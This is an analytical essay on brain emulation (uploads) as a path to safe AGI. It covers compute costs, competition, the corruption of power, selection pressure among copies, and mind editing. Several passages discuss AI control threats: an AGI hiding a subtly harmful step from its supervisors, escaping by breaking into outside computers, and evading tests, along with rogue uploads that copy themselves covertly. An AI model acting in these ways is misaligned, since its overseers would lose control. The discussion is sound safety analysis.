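Emulation will probably become cheaper as computers improve. Sandberg and Bostrom projected when a million dollars would buy enough computing for a real-time emulation. For a network of spiking neurons, they projected 2019 based on supercomputer trends and 2042 based on commodity computer trends. For a model that included the chemistry inside cells, they projected 2044 and 2087. The 2019 date was too early. On the assumptions above, 10¹⁸ operations a second take 500 chips, so a million dollars would be enough only if each chip cost $2,000 or less, and leading AI chips cost many times that.

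Cheaper chips would also make AGI cheaper. If the price of computing fell a thousandfold, a laboratory could afford a thousand times as many uploads, but each would still cost as much as 200,000 agents. The ratio would improve only if something made emulation alone cheaper, such as chips designed to imitate neurons or a discovery that emulations can leave out most of the biological detail. Cutting the computation an emulation needs from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁵ would reduce the ratio to 200. But researchers would have to know which details were safe to leave out, because leaving out too much would produce only a partial emulation.

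The value of cheaper chips depends on what the uploads are for. Uploads competing with AGI in a market need their costs to fall relative to AGI's. A team of uploads trying to finish its safety research before AGI exists mainly needs enough computing for itself, so it would benefit from cheaper chips even if AGI developers benefited equally, provided it could still finish first.

### Competing with people who use AGI

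If the drug company in the earlier example chose a thousand uploaded chemists over AGI, and each needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, they would fill the entire data centre. Each would occupy 500 chips and draw a megawatt. At $2 an hour per chip, each would cost $1,000 an hour before wages, so the company might well prefer biological chemists unless it needed the extra speed. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, each would need only half a chip and cost $1 an hour, much less than a biological chemist. Even then, a rival with an AGI that did equally good chemistry on a fraction of the computing could charge less for its drugs or do more research for the same money.

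Comparative advantage might keep uploads in work alongside AGI, but Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that it does not guarantee a living wage. The principle is that two parties can gain from trade even when one is better at everything, as long as each specialises in what it does relatively well. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, which numbered 3.25 million at their peak in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924, after the internal combustion engine arrived. There was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Uploads would need to pay for computing time. If AGI could put the same chips to more profitable use, uploads would have to outbid it for them or live on savings or public support.

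Competition might remove uploads gradually. The rival company might use AGI for routine work and keep a few uploaded chemists for decisions that called for human judgement. But each time AGI became good enough to make one of those decisions, the company would save money by letting it. Uploads would also face pressure to alter their own minds, since anyone who replaced a slow mental process with a better program could undercut those who refused.

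States have even stronger reasons not to fall behind. A government that relied only on uploads for its defence might face an enemy with faster and more numerous AGIs. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that if one country limits its AGI research, others may have an incentive to speed up theirs, because whoever gets AGI first could gain an enormous military and economic advantage. A government worried about the dangers of AGI might therefore build it anyway.

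The competition argument is weaker where everyone has to follow the same rules, because companies can survive safety laws that raise their costs if their competitors must obey them too. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that governments have regulated many technologies internationally, despite the difficulties. They think an AGI project would be easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but that its investments might still be large enough for others to detect. The size of AGI's advantage also matters. If uploads always cost twice as much as AGI, a modest tax on AGI or a general preference for human minds might keep them competitive. But if AGI kept improving while uploads stayed much the same, the reward for breaking the rules would keep growing.

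### Controlling AGI without matching it

People could be safe without being the most capable minds in the world. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe Hanson's proposal to rely on a legal system that both humans and AGIs have an interest in upholding. Humans might then own only a small fraction of the world's wealth and still live well, much as retired people keep their savings even though younger people could band together and take them. Sotala and Yampolskiy doubt that law would be enough. AGIs could respect property rights and still trick people into bad bargains, or later find they no longer needed to respect those rights. Somebody would also have to enforce the law against AGIs, and Sotala and Yampolskiy think biological humans with ordinary AI tools could not do it alone.

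Uploads might help with enforcement even if they were less capable than the AGIs they supervised, because checking a plan can be much easier than devising it. But an AGI trying to deceive its supervisor could look for a plan whose harmful step was too subtle for the supervisor to notice. And if each upload took 10¹⁸ operations a second to run, uploads could check only a tiny part of what AGI did.

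A fluent reader takes in about five tokens a second. The 200 million agents in the example would produce ten billion tokens a second, and an equally large data centre full of uploads could read about 5,000 of them, or one in every two million. Running the uploads ten times as fast would not change this, because the data centre could then run only a tenth as many. Even if each upload needed only 10¹⁵ operations a second, they could read only one token in 2,000. AI monitors that need less compute would therefore have to choose what the uploads looked at, and the uploads would have to trust the monitors. This might be good enough if only a few of the AGI's actions could do serious damage and the monitors reliably recognised them. Biological supervisors could also review many of those actions at much lower cost, so it would make sense to save the uploads for decisions that could not wait.

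Sotala and Yampolskiy expect uploads who existed before AGI to keep control for only a limited time, during which controlling the hardware would give them another source of power. An AGI would start with whatever computers its developers gave it, and uploads who ran the data centres could limit its share and cut it off at short notice. They could not rely on outnumbering it. With 1 per cent of the example data centre, an AGI that needed as little computing power as the agent could make two million copies of itself, while the other 99 per cent would support fewer than a thousand uploads at 10¹⁸. The uploads' control of the hardware would protect them only until the AGI broke into computers elsewhere or persuaded someone to rent it some.

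## The objection that humans are not inherently friendly

Any uploaded person who could match AGI could probably also overpower everyone who had stayed biological. Advocates of uploading usually expect that she wouldn't, because she is human and they would have chosen her for her character. Critics answer that humans, with the motives they have, are fairly safe only when others can stop them.

### The argument from inherited motives

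A faithful emulation inherits the motives of its original. An uploaded engineer would care about the same things she did before the scan, which is why a laboratory would want her. She would also be just as proud, as partial to her friends and as sure of her own opinions.

Those motives developed among people of roughly equal strength. The strongest man in a village still had to sleep, and a few weaker neighbours acting together could kill him. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who may turn against him. Someone may behave well partly out of conscience and partly because of what other people would do to her if she didn't. Outsiders can seldom tell how much each contributes, because both usually lead to the same behaviour.

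Uploading removes much of the outside pressure. At a thousandfold speed-up, the engineer would have most of a year to plan while her neighbours slept for one night. She could store backups, so destroying one copy would not stop her, and she could give the jobs of soldiers and officials to copies of herself. Even with the same motives as before, she might do things she would never have dared to do, so even a perfect copy of a decent person might not be friendly.

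The argument shows only that a person's good behavior among equals doesn't prove how that person would behave if they had no equals. Many people treat infants, patients and animals well even when nobody would catch them doing otherwise, and an upload of such a person might treat biological humans equally well.

*3. Uploading*, part of an online series called *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, goes further and argues that people confuse having human desires with caring about other people's desires. Stalin had human desires, but they did not help the citizens of Russia. If humans were naturally aligned with one another, they would never have needed locks or police. The author grants that most people have a conscience, so they are generally not quite as badly misaligned as an AI that wants only to make paperclips. But a truly aligned agent would have no self-interest, and even very good parents are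 not that selfless towards their children.

Uploads would be no better aligned with one another. Someone who uploaded early and raised her IQ to 1,000 would still be helpless against an upload with Stalin's morals and an IQ of 10,000. The author thinks the only practical way for minds of such different abilities to share a society is for an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload to enforce the law. On this view, somebody would have to align an AI before uploading could be safe, so uploading could not solve the alignment problem as some people hope.

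Friendliness does not require complete selflessness, since a person can have ambitions of her own and still reliably leave others safe and well off. The evidence from autocrats is also weaker than it looks, as the author partly concedes, because most of them fought their way to power and may have been unusually ruthless to begin with. Still, the author argues that virtual palaces full of virtual servants would not satisfy would-be dictators, because they also want to make other people obey, and because a dictator with many enemies cannot safely retire.

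The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a similar doubt in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, he thinks it is unclear whether human nature is a desirable template for more powerful minds, because humans are often not very nice. He adds that emulations would be harder to predict once modified.

### Cruel uploads and indifferent machines

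An AI that cared nothing about humans might kill them all to take their resources, but it would have no particular reason to make them suffer. Some humans want others to suffer, out of revenge, sadism or a belief that sinners deserve it. A cruel upload with enough power could therefore cause an outcome worse than extinction.

In the comments on *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, one reader supposes that at least one person alive would happily recreate Hell and start sending people there. Another worries that people will run private servers full of emulations and do whatever they like to them. Governments might not protect the victims for long. Democracies are stable partly because their citizens could rise up, which emulations on somebody else's server could not do.

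Uploading would also make cruelty easier. Death limits what a torturer can do to a biological victim, but the owner of a server could restore an upload from a backup and start again. An upload run at a thousand times normal speed would suffer for a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

How much the risk of a cruel upload counts against uploading depends on how likely such cruelty is and how much worse than death it would be. Very few people would want to torture strangers for centuries, so someone who mainly wants to prevent extinction might still prefer a powerful upload to an AI with unknown goals. Someone who thinks extreme suffering is much worse than extinction might prefer the AI, although an indifferent AI could also cause suffering if that served its goals.

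### Distorted minds

The argument so far has assumed a perfect copy. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) accepts that a sufficiently accurate emulation could keep all of a person's beliefs, desires and personality. But he thinks a cruder technique would probably come first and produce a "distorted human-ish mind".

Commercial pressure could make companies more likely to sell emulations that work well but lack human values. *Superintelligence 27* notes that inheriting someone's values may require a more accurate emulation than doing useful work does. Suppose a company scans an accountant and gets a partial emulation that balances books perfectly but feels no guilt. Customers would notice mistakes in the accounts long before they noticed the missing guilt, so the company could start selling copies straight away. Making the emulation more accurate would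 cost money and might not bring in more customers.

Testers could look for such faults by comparing the upload with the original engineer, but scanning would probably have destroyed her brain. They would then have to rely on earlier recordings and on people who had known her well. A friend would quickly notice if the upload had forgotten their holiday together, but a slightly weaker reluctance to deceive strangers might not show up until the upload had something to gain by it.

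Distortion makes the uploaded person harder to predict, and possibly worse. Doctors have at least studied biological humans whose brains work abnormally, but a software error could give her a combination of traits that no living person has ever had. The laboratory would then lose its main reason for preferring her to de novo AI.

### Experiments on power

It is hard to tell from history whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power. Researchers can separate the two by assigning power at random. *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) did this with business students in Switzerland, who played for real money.

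Their starting point was a simple model of temptation. A leader chooses how much to take, x, and gets the benefit

U = L + lx − c(p) × max(x − n, 0),

where L is the money the leader starts with, l is the gain from each extra unit taken, and n is the most that other people consider acceptable. Taking more than n has a psychological cost of c(p) per unit, which the researchers expected to fall as the leader's power p rose. A leader breaks the norm when l is greater than c(p).

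The first experiment had 478 participants, of whom 162 became leaders. Each leader had either one follower or three and made one anonymous decision about how to pay them. With one follower, the standard division gave the leader 220 points and the follower 190. The leader could keep that division, give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 extra points and reduce the follower's payment by 60. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave them 150 extra points and reduced their followers' combined payment by 180.

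Leaders with one follower and three options had an estimated 39 per cent chance of choosing a selfish one. The chance rose to 61 per cent with three followers, 59 per cent with a fourth option, and 78 per cent with both.

The second experiment tested whether leaders would break a rule they had endorsed. Before anyone knew who would lead, the researchers asked all participants what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3 per cent chose the selfish option. Everyone saw this result. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions each. After the fifth, 72 of them gained two more followers, and after the tenth, the same 72 could also choose the most selfish option. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness beforehand, 47 per cent of those without extra power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19 per cent of those with extra power.

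These results are worrying for anyone who hopes to choose uploads by asking about their principles. More than half of the leaders broke their own standard even without extra power. Scores on an honesty questionnaire taken weeks earlier predicted how selfishly leaders behaved at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected leaders from the effect of gaining power.

The experiments don't quite show that power weakened anyone's conscience. A leader who would not cheat for 50 points might do so for 150, even if cheating felt just as wrong. When a leader with three followers took 50 points, each follower lost only 20, which may have seemed less serious than taking 60 from one person. An upload would have far more to gain, and the harm would be spread over far more people, whom she would never meet.

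Other researchers have found that the effect of power depends on character. DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, surveyed working adults and ran a laboratory experiment on moral identity, which is roughly how much being a good person matters to someone's sense of who they are. When people felt powerful, those with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly and those with a strong one acted less selfishly, apparently because power made the second group more aware of the moral side of their decisions. Moral identity may be a better guide than the honesty questionnaire, but the studies also differ in that people in this one felt powerful, while people in the other had actual power over someone's pay.

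The closest thing to a replication of the Swiss experiments is *Does Power Corrupt the Mind?* (2019), which also varied the number of followers and the number of options. Having more followers made leaders reason less from moral principles, and having more options enabled them to act in their own interest. *Cheating at the Top* offers a partly different explanation. It found that dishonesty was more consistently associated with a dominant personality than with power. It predicts that the link between power and misconduct will be strongest where people compete for power or put themselves forward, and weaker where they take turns.

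The hormonal part of the Swiss result is less secure. Bendahan and colleagues found that power had the largest effect on leaders with high testosterone, and Mead (2018) suggested that a growing sense of entitlement might connect power with corruption in such people. But *No evidence for an association of testosterone and cortisol hair concentrations*, a large study of young adults, found no relation between testosterone and how much people gave away in a similar game. That study did not examine whether testosterone changes the effect of power. If testosterone does, an upload's conduct would depend partly on how her designers modelled her hormones.

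None of these experiments came close to testing what an upload could do. The Swiss leaders earned at most about $98, and nobody's life was at stake. Many people who would take a few dollars from a fellow student would never help to overthrow a government. But an upload might hold power for subjective centuries, and fifteen rounds were enough to make the students more selfish. The experiments support the general claim that ordinary people behave worse when they can gain more at others' expense. A laboratory can't use them to estimate how likely its engineer is to become a tyrant.

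### How many people are dangerous

The prevalence of psychopathy, a personality pattern that includes antisocial behaviour and typically a lack of empathy or remorse, gives a rough idea of how many people might be dangerous from the start. Coid and colleagues (2009) put it at 0.6 per cent in a survey of households in Great Britain. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) combined 15 studies covering 11,497 people and estimated it at 4.5 per cent.

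Much of this difference comes from how researchers define and measure psychopathy. Sanz-García and colleagues found that the figure fell to 1.2 per cent in studies that used the PCL-R, the standard clinical assessment. They also found higher rates among men and in samples from organisations, so a laboratory that recruited successful managers might select more psychopaths than one that picked people at random. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* mentions studies of particular groups that reported rates as high as 12 or 21 per cent.

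Psychopathy is a poor measure of how dangerous an upload would be. Most people with psychopathic traits never kill anyone, and someone without them could do terrible things for a cause. One commenter on the 2025 post describes otherwise decent people whose highest moral values include strict control over how others behave. Such a person might show no psychopathic traits on any test and still be a very dangerous upload. One in a hundred is a reasonable working figure for the share of uploads who would be dangerous, but the true share could be several times higher or lower, and it would depend on how much power the uploads had.

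### A better-known kind of mind

People who favour uploading can accept that humans are not inherently friendly and still prefer uploads to de novo AI. Psychologists have studied humans for more than a century, whereas nobody has comparable experience with the motives of a new kind of machine. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) cites the researcher Daniel Eth, who suggested that emulation is probably the best path to safe AGI, especially if the people emulated are particularly moral.

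Everitt and colleagues also cite Bostrom and Yudkowsky's reply that an upload might be less moral than her original, because her surroundings and abilities would be so different. Psychologists have learned about humans by studying people who had bodies, aged, needed one another and could not copy themselves. Their findings would be a good guide to an upload who ran at normal speed in a familiar-looking virtual office, but a much poorer guide to one who had lived for five hundred subjective years among her own copies.

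According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom also replies that designers could take care to build an AI they understood. That favours AI designed to be understandable, but companies have mostly trained large networks whose workings they only partly understand. We do seem to know better what to expect from a recent upload of a kind and sensible person than from such a network. This advantage would shrink as the upload was increasingly sped up, copied or modified.

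### Choosing and testing the first uploads

Laboratories could also choose whom to upload. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy, 2018) compares the decision to choosing "what sort of god we would like to have" and looks for guidance in how NASA picked the first astronauts, among other examples.

Feygin and colleagues want volunteers aged 21 to 65 who are compassionate, charitable, averse to conflict and content with their lives, and who care more about everyone's welfare than about power. They would exclude anyone with a conviction for violent crime, a serious brain injury or certain psychiatric diagnoses. The diagnoses include antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder, but also schizophrenia and bipolar disorder, which are poor indicators of whether a person is cruel. Feygin and colleagues would also exclude members of the research team and their relatives,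 who might feel pressure to volunteer.

Selection would begin with a worldwide call for applicants, followed by long tests of personality and values. The remaining candidates would then live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford, so the researchers could see how they behaved when not trying to impress anyone.

Even an imperfect test would help a good deal. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them are dangerous, and the test rejects 90 per cent of the dangerous applicants and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Ten dangerous people and 8,910 safe ones would pass, so the share of dangerous people would fall from one in 100 to about one in 900. If applicants learned to fool the test and it caught only half of the dangerous ones, the share would be about one in 180.

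Applicants would have a strong incentive to fool the screening test. Feygin and colleagues point out that the first upload would gain a form of immortality, and she might also gain more power than anyone in history. Relying on volunteers could therefore attract the kind of people that the findings in *Cheating at the Top* give reason to avoid. If 500 of the 10,000 applicants were dangerous, even the better test would let through about one dangerous person for every 170 safe ones. The laboratory might do better to approach people who had never thought of applying, although they would still have to consent.

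A harder problem is that nobody can observe how a biological candidate would use power she has never had. Living together for a year would show only how she treats her equals. The Swiss students could have sincerely told the researchers that they disapproved of selfish leaders, and most would then have behaved selfishly anyway.

Testing could continue after the scan, using methods that don't work on biological people. Researchers could put a copy of the engineer in a virtual world where she seemed to have seized control of a government, watch what she did, and repeat the test with different temptations. They could also record the activity of her whole brain. In a comment on *3. Uploading*, one reader proposes going further and editing an upload until she is safe, if humanity has no better way to align AI, but calls this dystopian because it means experimenting on something very like an enslaved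 person. The tests would also be much less useful if the engineer guessed that she was being tested, which an AI safety researcher would be quite likely to do.

### Whether a group can restrain its worst members

Feygin and colleagues would prefer to upload several AI safety researchers at once, in case one of them behaved badly. The 2025 post also proposes starting with more than ten people, once the technology has been well tested. If a few turned out to be "evil sociopaths", the others would have to band together and enforce norms, as people do now.

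A larger group is more likely to include someone dangerous. If a fraction d of people are dangerous and a laboratory chooses n people independently, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − (1 − d)ⁿ.

| Share of candidates who are dangerous | Chance of at least one in a group of 10 | Chance of at least one in a group of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.11 per cent (one in 900, after the better test) | 1 per cent | 11 per cent |
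| 0.6 per cent | 6 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 10 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 4.5 per cent | 37 per cent | 99 per cent |

A majority of dangerous uploads is far less likely. If one person in a hundred is dangerous, the chance that six or more in a group of ten are dangerous is about one in five billion. The good uploads would almost certainly start with a large majority, unless a common scanning fault had distorted them all.

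Law-abiding uploads might not keep their majority. A biological criminal who wants accomplices has to persuade other people, any of whom might report him, but a criminal upload could copy herself. If she doubled her numbers every day, there would be 1,024 of her after ten days, outnumbering a thousand law-abiding uploads. The copies would begin with her aims and know her plans.

So the other uploads would need to notice early. After five days there would be only 32 copies, and a thousand uploads could probably deal with them. The thousand could also start copying themselves at the same rate, which would preserve their advantage of about 31 to one. If they waited until the tenth day, there would be 1,024 copies and they would have lost that advantage.

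If each copy needed 10¹⁸ operations a second, 1,024 copies would more than fill the one-gigawatt data centre described earlier, and somebody would surely notice. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, they would fit on 512 chips, which a rogue upload might be able to rent under a false name. Reducing the compute that emulation needs would help uploads keep up with AGI, but it would also make it harder for them to police one another.

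Speed and self-improvement raise the same problem without any copying. An upload who secretly ran a hundred times faster than her colleagues would have more than three subjective months to prepare for each daily meeting. Uploads could restrain one another well, much as rough equality keeps biological people in check, if somebody kept their speeds equal and their numbers limited from the day the first upload started running.

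### Friendly to the original or friendly to everyone

*Alignment as uploading with more steps* presents uploading as a proof that a stronger agent can be aligned with a weaker one. An emulation of the author's brain, run at high speed, would be far more capable than the original. Yet the author expects that the upload would still care about the same people and projects as the original, and would feel sentimentally attached to the original.

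The author gives two versions of this idea. "Weak upload sufficiency" means that a typical upload cares at least a little about her original. If she came to control the world, she would protect the original from danger and try to improve the original's life. "Strong upload sufficiency" means that an upload can be almost perfectly aligned with her original, even putting the original's interests before her own. The author is confident of the weak version and thinks the strong one is approximately true for some people. Both could fail if uploads are treated badly. An upload forced to work without reward might turn against her original, and one who ran ten thousand times faster than everything around her might go insane.

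Even the strong version concerns only the relation between an upload and one particular person. A perfect upload of Stalin, wholly devoted to the original, would satisfy it. The post's author acknowledges this, rejecting the idea of shared "human values" and advocating only the alignment of one agent with one person. The strong version is reasonable evidence that the engineer could trust her own upload, but whether her neighbours could trust it would depend on how much she had cared about them.

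The post also suggests a way to get the same result without a brain scanner. Researchers would train an AI model from scratch to predict a person's actions, using recordings of her brain activity as an aid. They would gradually make the recordings more out of date, so that the model had to predict her choices instead of reading them off from the recordings. The author hopes that such a model would in effect become an emulation of her, and warns against starting from a large existing model, which might already be much more intelligent than she is.

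Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI safety, objects to the plan in the comments. He doubts that the model would imitate the person correctly in unfamiliar situations, such as having power over everyone else, because machine learning models have long performed poorly on cases unlike their training data. The author replies that methods are improving quickly in practice and that the problem looks solvable.

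Dai's deeper worry is that some faithful uploads would commit atrocities with the resources of whole stars or galaxies, and that others would waste those resources through mistaken values. Most people's values are confused, and there may be a correct way to sort them out that an upload would be unable or unwilling to find. A plan that relied on her would then make her confusion permanent. The author answers that uploads could work on such questions after the immediate danger from AGI had passed, and that an emulation society could prevent atrocities through good government. But the author concedes that humanity's record is not encouraging, since countries with laws against cruelty to animals still allow factory farming.

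The author suggests choosing the first few batches of uploads for their philosophical competence. Dai expects many people to oppose this because the group would not be representative, and he thinks it would contain, for example, far more atheists than the general population. He would rather pause AI for decades while people work out how to answer philosophical questions reliably. Uploading carefully selected people seems "somewhat ok" to him but a lot scarier, partly because power corrupts.

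He also asks why the first uploads, once they had power, would upload anyone else. The author admits to having no way to guarantee a place among the first uploads, and says that an early upload of the author would probably next upload many rationalists, the community around the forum. People outside that community would have to rely on the early uploads caring about strangers.

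## Whether uploads would keep human values

If the first uploads are decent people who care about strangers, that protects everyone else only as long as the uploads who hold power later are decent too. A biological society replaces its members over decades, but an upload society could replace most of its members in weeks by copying some people more than others. It could also edit its members' minds or join them to software and to one another.

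### Employers would choose whom to copy

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) imagines an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, and she applies the same test to the next offer. As copies multiply and pay falls, lawyers who want more from life stop agreeing, and the copying continues with whoever will work for least. Hanson expects a large fraction of all contract lawyers to be copies of that one person. Gizmodo later quoted him as saying that an employer could train one good lawyer and then make a billion copies.

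Lenders would add to this pressure. Each copy needs a computer, and Hanson expects investors to fund capable uploads with "extreme and pliable" values, since these uploads are the most likely to repay. An unscrupulous investor might try drugs or torture on an upload, restarting her from the same saved state until something made her work harder. Hanson doesn't advocate this, and he suspects that people already vary enough to make it unnecessary.

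The most successful uploads would copy themselves whenever it was profitable and spend little on anything that didn't make them more productive. They would see being deleted as no worse than drinking too much at a party and not remembering it.

Biological people don't live like this, partly because evolution is too slow to make them. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that a man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks constantly. Few men do, because human desires evolved before sperm banks existed. Children also often reject their parents' values, whereas a copy of an upload starts with exactly the original's values.

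People enjoy humour, love, games and art because such tastes helped their ancestors. In a scenario that Bostrom calls "All-Work-And-No-Fun", those tastes are no longer an advantage, and uploads who are content with endless drudgery replace the rest. Art and play might survive as hard-to-fake signs of ability, like a peacock's tail. Bostrom doubts it, because much display in nature serves to attract mates, and uploads reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect an upload's mind directly, which would be easier than judging its abilities from its poetry. Bostrom argues that nobody has good grounds for trusting evolution to avoid this outcome, though he doesn't predict it. *Superintelligence 18*, a summary of his later treatment of the subject, raises the more hopeful possibility that happy minds work harder.

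This kind of selection wouldn't necessarily make uploads cruel, since employers and lenders value people who keep their promises. But kindness towards biological people who have nothing to offer in return wouldn't earn an upload extra copies, and she might end up with fewer if it took her time or money.

### How a small advantage adds up

Suppose one upload in 1,000 is willing to give up holidays, and that in every round of copying these uploads leave 1 per cent more copies than the others. If p₀ is the trait's initial share of the population and s is its advantage, its share after n rounds is

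pₙ = p₀(1 + s)ⁿ / (p₀(1 + s)ⁿ + 1 − p₀).

| Rounds of copying | Share of uploads who give up holidays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 per cent |
| 250 | 1.2 per cent |
| 500 | 13 per cent |
| 694 | 50 per cent |
| 1,000 | 95 per cent |

At one round a week, 1,000 rounds take about 19 years, while 1,000 generations of biological people would take 25,000 years. The change is easy to miss at first because the trait is still rare after a quarter of the rounds.

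The model assumes that every copy inherits the trait and keeps it, that the advantage stays the same however common the trait becomes, and that nobody intervenes. It also leaves out chance. A standard result in population genetics gives a single carrier with a 1 per cent advantage only about a 2 per cent chance of founding a lasting line in a population of steady size. The trait would therefore probably die out in a society of 1,000 uploads with one carrier, but would almost certainly spread in a society of a million with 1,000 carriers.

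Selection by real employers could be much faster than in the model. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, suppose that the best worker in a profession is 0.1 per cent better than the second best and is willing to be copied without limit. In the model, an advantage that small would take about 6,900 rounds to spread from one upload in 1,000 to half of them, but employers who could compare the two workers might all choose the best one straight away.

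Copying also passes on all of a person's traits together. Sexual reproduction mixes the traits of two parents, but an employer who copies an upload for her diligence also copies her temper and her politics. If the society began with 1,000 different people and only one was willing to give up holidays, 95 per cent of its members would eventually be copies of her, assuming her line survived the early rounds. They could be kind or callous, depending on her other traits.

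A small tax would be enough to stop the trait from spreading. If it reduced the carriers' copying by 2 per cent a round, their relative growth would be 1.01 × 0.98, or about 0.99, and they would slowly become rarer. Bostrom proposes such a policy, with subsidies for minds that keep the qualities people value. He thinks it would have to cover the whole world, because a country that refused to impose the tax would outgrow those that did. The policy would therefore require what he calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, such as a democratic world government, a stable alliance or a dictatorship.

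He doubts that anyone could prevent the problem by excluding people who would happily copy themselves many times and give up leisure. Some people alive today are like this, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove them from the population. A laboratory that uploaded only ten people could leave them out, but this would work only until someone else acquired the technology.

Selection by copying is mainly a problem for plans in which uploads compete with AGI or replace it in the workforce. A team of twenty uploaded safety researchers in one laboratory would face much less of this selection because it would not go through a thousand rounds of hiring.

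### Copies that die for the group

Shulman expects selection to favour self-sacrificing groups of copies, which he calls "superorganisms". Such a group could copy an alert upload for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. Most people would try to escape deletion, so groups whose members accepted it would have an advantage.

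Shulman suggests that a soldier who would die once for her country might do so a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life's projects. In a survey he cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere. An upload who cared only about her own future copies would still have reason to encourage loyalty among them. If she made two and cared equally about both, she would want them to care about each other.

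Such loyalty could be dangerous to everyone outside the group. Shulman imagines a country that could destroy its enemy in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own population to retaliation. People who valued their own lives would find this horrifying. A superorganism could replace its dead with new copies, so it might consider the attack worthwhile.

In his reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson argues that it is hard for a group to keep the same values. Teams and firms do this fairly well, but nations do it much less well, because people in different circumstances adapt in different ways. A group that kept restarting the same saved person would also learn less, since a copy who was good at most jobs would be worse at each than a specialist. Hanson thinks contracts could provide most of the same benefits. For example, a copy could agree before she existed that her life would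 end when she could no longer pay for it.

Hanson's reply is a reason to think a single superorganism is less likely to take over the world. It is less reassuring about values, because he grants that selection would still somewhat favor uploads who peacefully accepted such contracts.

### Editing a mind without changing its motives

Copying an upload can spread only motives that somebody already has, but editing one could create new motives. Shulman warns that competition could force uploads to accept edits even if these sometimes changed people's values or drove them insane.

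Some uploads might change their motives deliberately. Koene expects some minds to learn to modify their own reward mechanisms, the processes that make some outcomes satisfying, to gain more reward over time. He thinks humans have already begun to do this. He also warns that a mind with no fixed purpose rooted in its drives can become nihilistic. If the uploaded engineer found safety checks tedious, she could edit herself to enjoy them. That might make her better at her job, but she could get the same pleasure with less effort by editing herself to feel that she had already done them.

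Accidental changes could be harder to prevent. To make the engineer much more intelligent without altering her preferences, technicians would have to know what those preferences were, including how they applied to situations she had never considered. Nobody has a theory of preferences that precise. Technicians could make only small improvements, which would leave her recognisably human but of limited help against AGI, or they could make large ones and risk changing her preferences. Even an edit that looks harmless might affect her character. People forgive one another partly because they forget, so an engineer with perfect memory might hold grudges for centuries even if nobody had edited her moral beliefs.

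This argument shows that nobody could be confident that a large improvement had left an upload's motives unchanged, but it does not prove that greater intelligence must change what someone cares about. Children become far more capable as they grow up, and many stay kind. People who favour uploading can also reply that a small change in values is worth accepting if the alternative is an AGI with no human values.

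Repeated small changes could still add up to a large one. If an edit slightly weakened the engineer's concern for strangers, she would care less about them when deciding on the next edit, so she might see no reason to undo the first. If each edit moved her values one unit in a random direction, 100 edits would typically leave them about ten units from where they started. If competition pushed every edit in the same direction, they would end up 100 units away.

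The head-start plan avoids this danger, since its team could refuse every edit.

### Joining minds to software and to one another

Uploads might also give up parts of their minds voluntarily, as Moravec predicted. In Bostrom's version, researchers learn to separate mental abilities into modules that work with other people's minds. An upload who rarely does arithmetic deletes her own ability and rents a better module when she needs it. Later she rents modules to put her thoughts into words and then to make her personal decisions. Uploads who insist on doing their own thinking are less efficient, and those who outsource it gradually replace them.

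If specialised modules replaced whole minds, the result could be an extremely advanced economy in which nobody is conscious. Bostrom allows that whole human-like minds might remain the most efficient, because a module for mathematics might have to fit closely with one particular person's language and judgement. But he sees no strong reason to count on this.

Sotala and Valpola consider what would happen if people merged. If one computer emulates two brains, connecting a neuron in one to a neuron in the other might be little different from connecting two neurons within a single brain. An economist and a physicist who merged could notice links between their subjects that neither would see alone. Merging could also create trust, because people who shared one set of desires would have no reason to leave the work to each other.

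Sotala and Valpola warn that when two minds merge, even compatible preferences could interact to produce new ones that nobody could anticipate. They also give the example of two communists who merge and then discover, after further study, that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could also build a deliberately flawed mind and trick a group into absorbing it. A laboratory that had tested two people would therefore have to test the merged mind from scratch.

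If merging gave uploads an advantage, selection would favour those who didn't care about preserving their separate identities. Sotala and Valpola compare such uploads to bacteria, which readily take in one another's genes. In the extreme case, minds might share almost all their memories and skills and differ only in their ultimate goals.

### Restoring people from saved copies

Supporters of uploading have a strong reply to all these worries. The laboratory could keep a copy of the engineer as she was on her first day and restart it at any time, whatever happened to her later copies. No human institution can do this. Judges interpreting an old constitution, for example, have its drafters' words but must guess what the drafters, now dead, would have thought.

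If an upload feels a little different after a while, Salamon's remedy is to "reboot from disk". Shulman suggests replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work, before her values have time to change. Researchers who had tested one copy would know that every other copy started with the same loyalties. According to Bostrom, checking that a copy is identical before running it could also make copying errors negligible.

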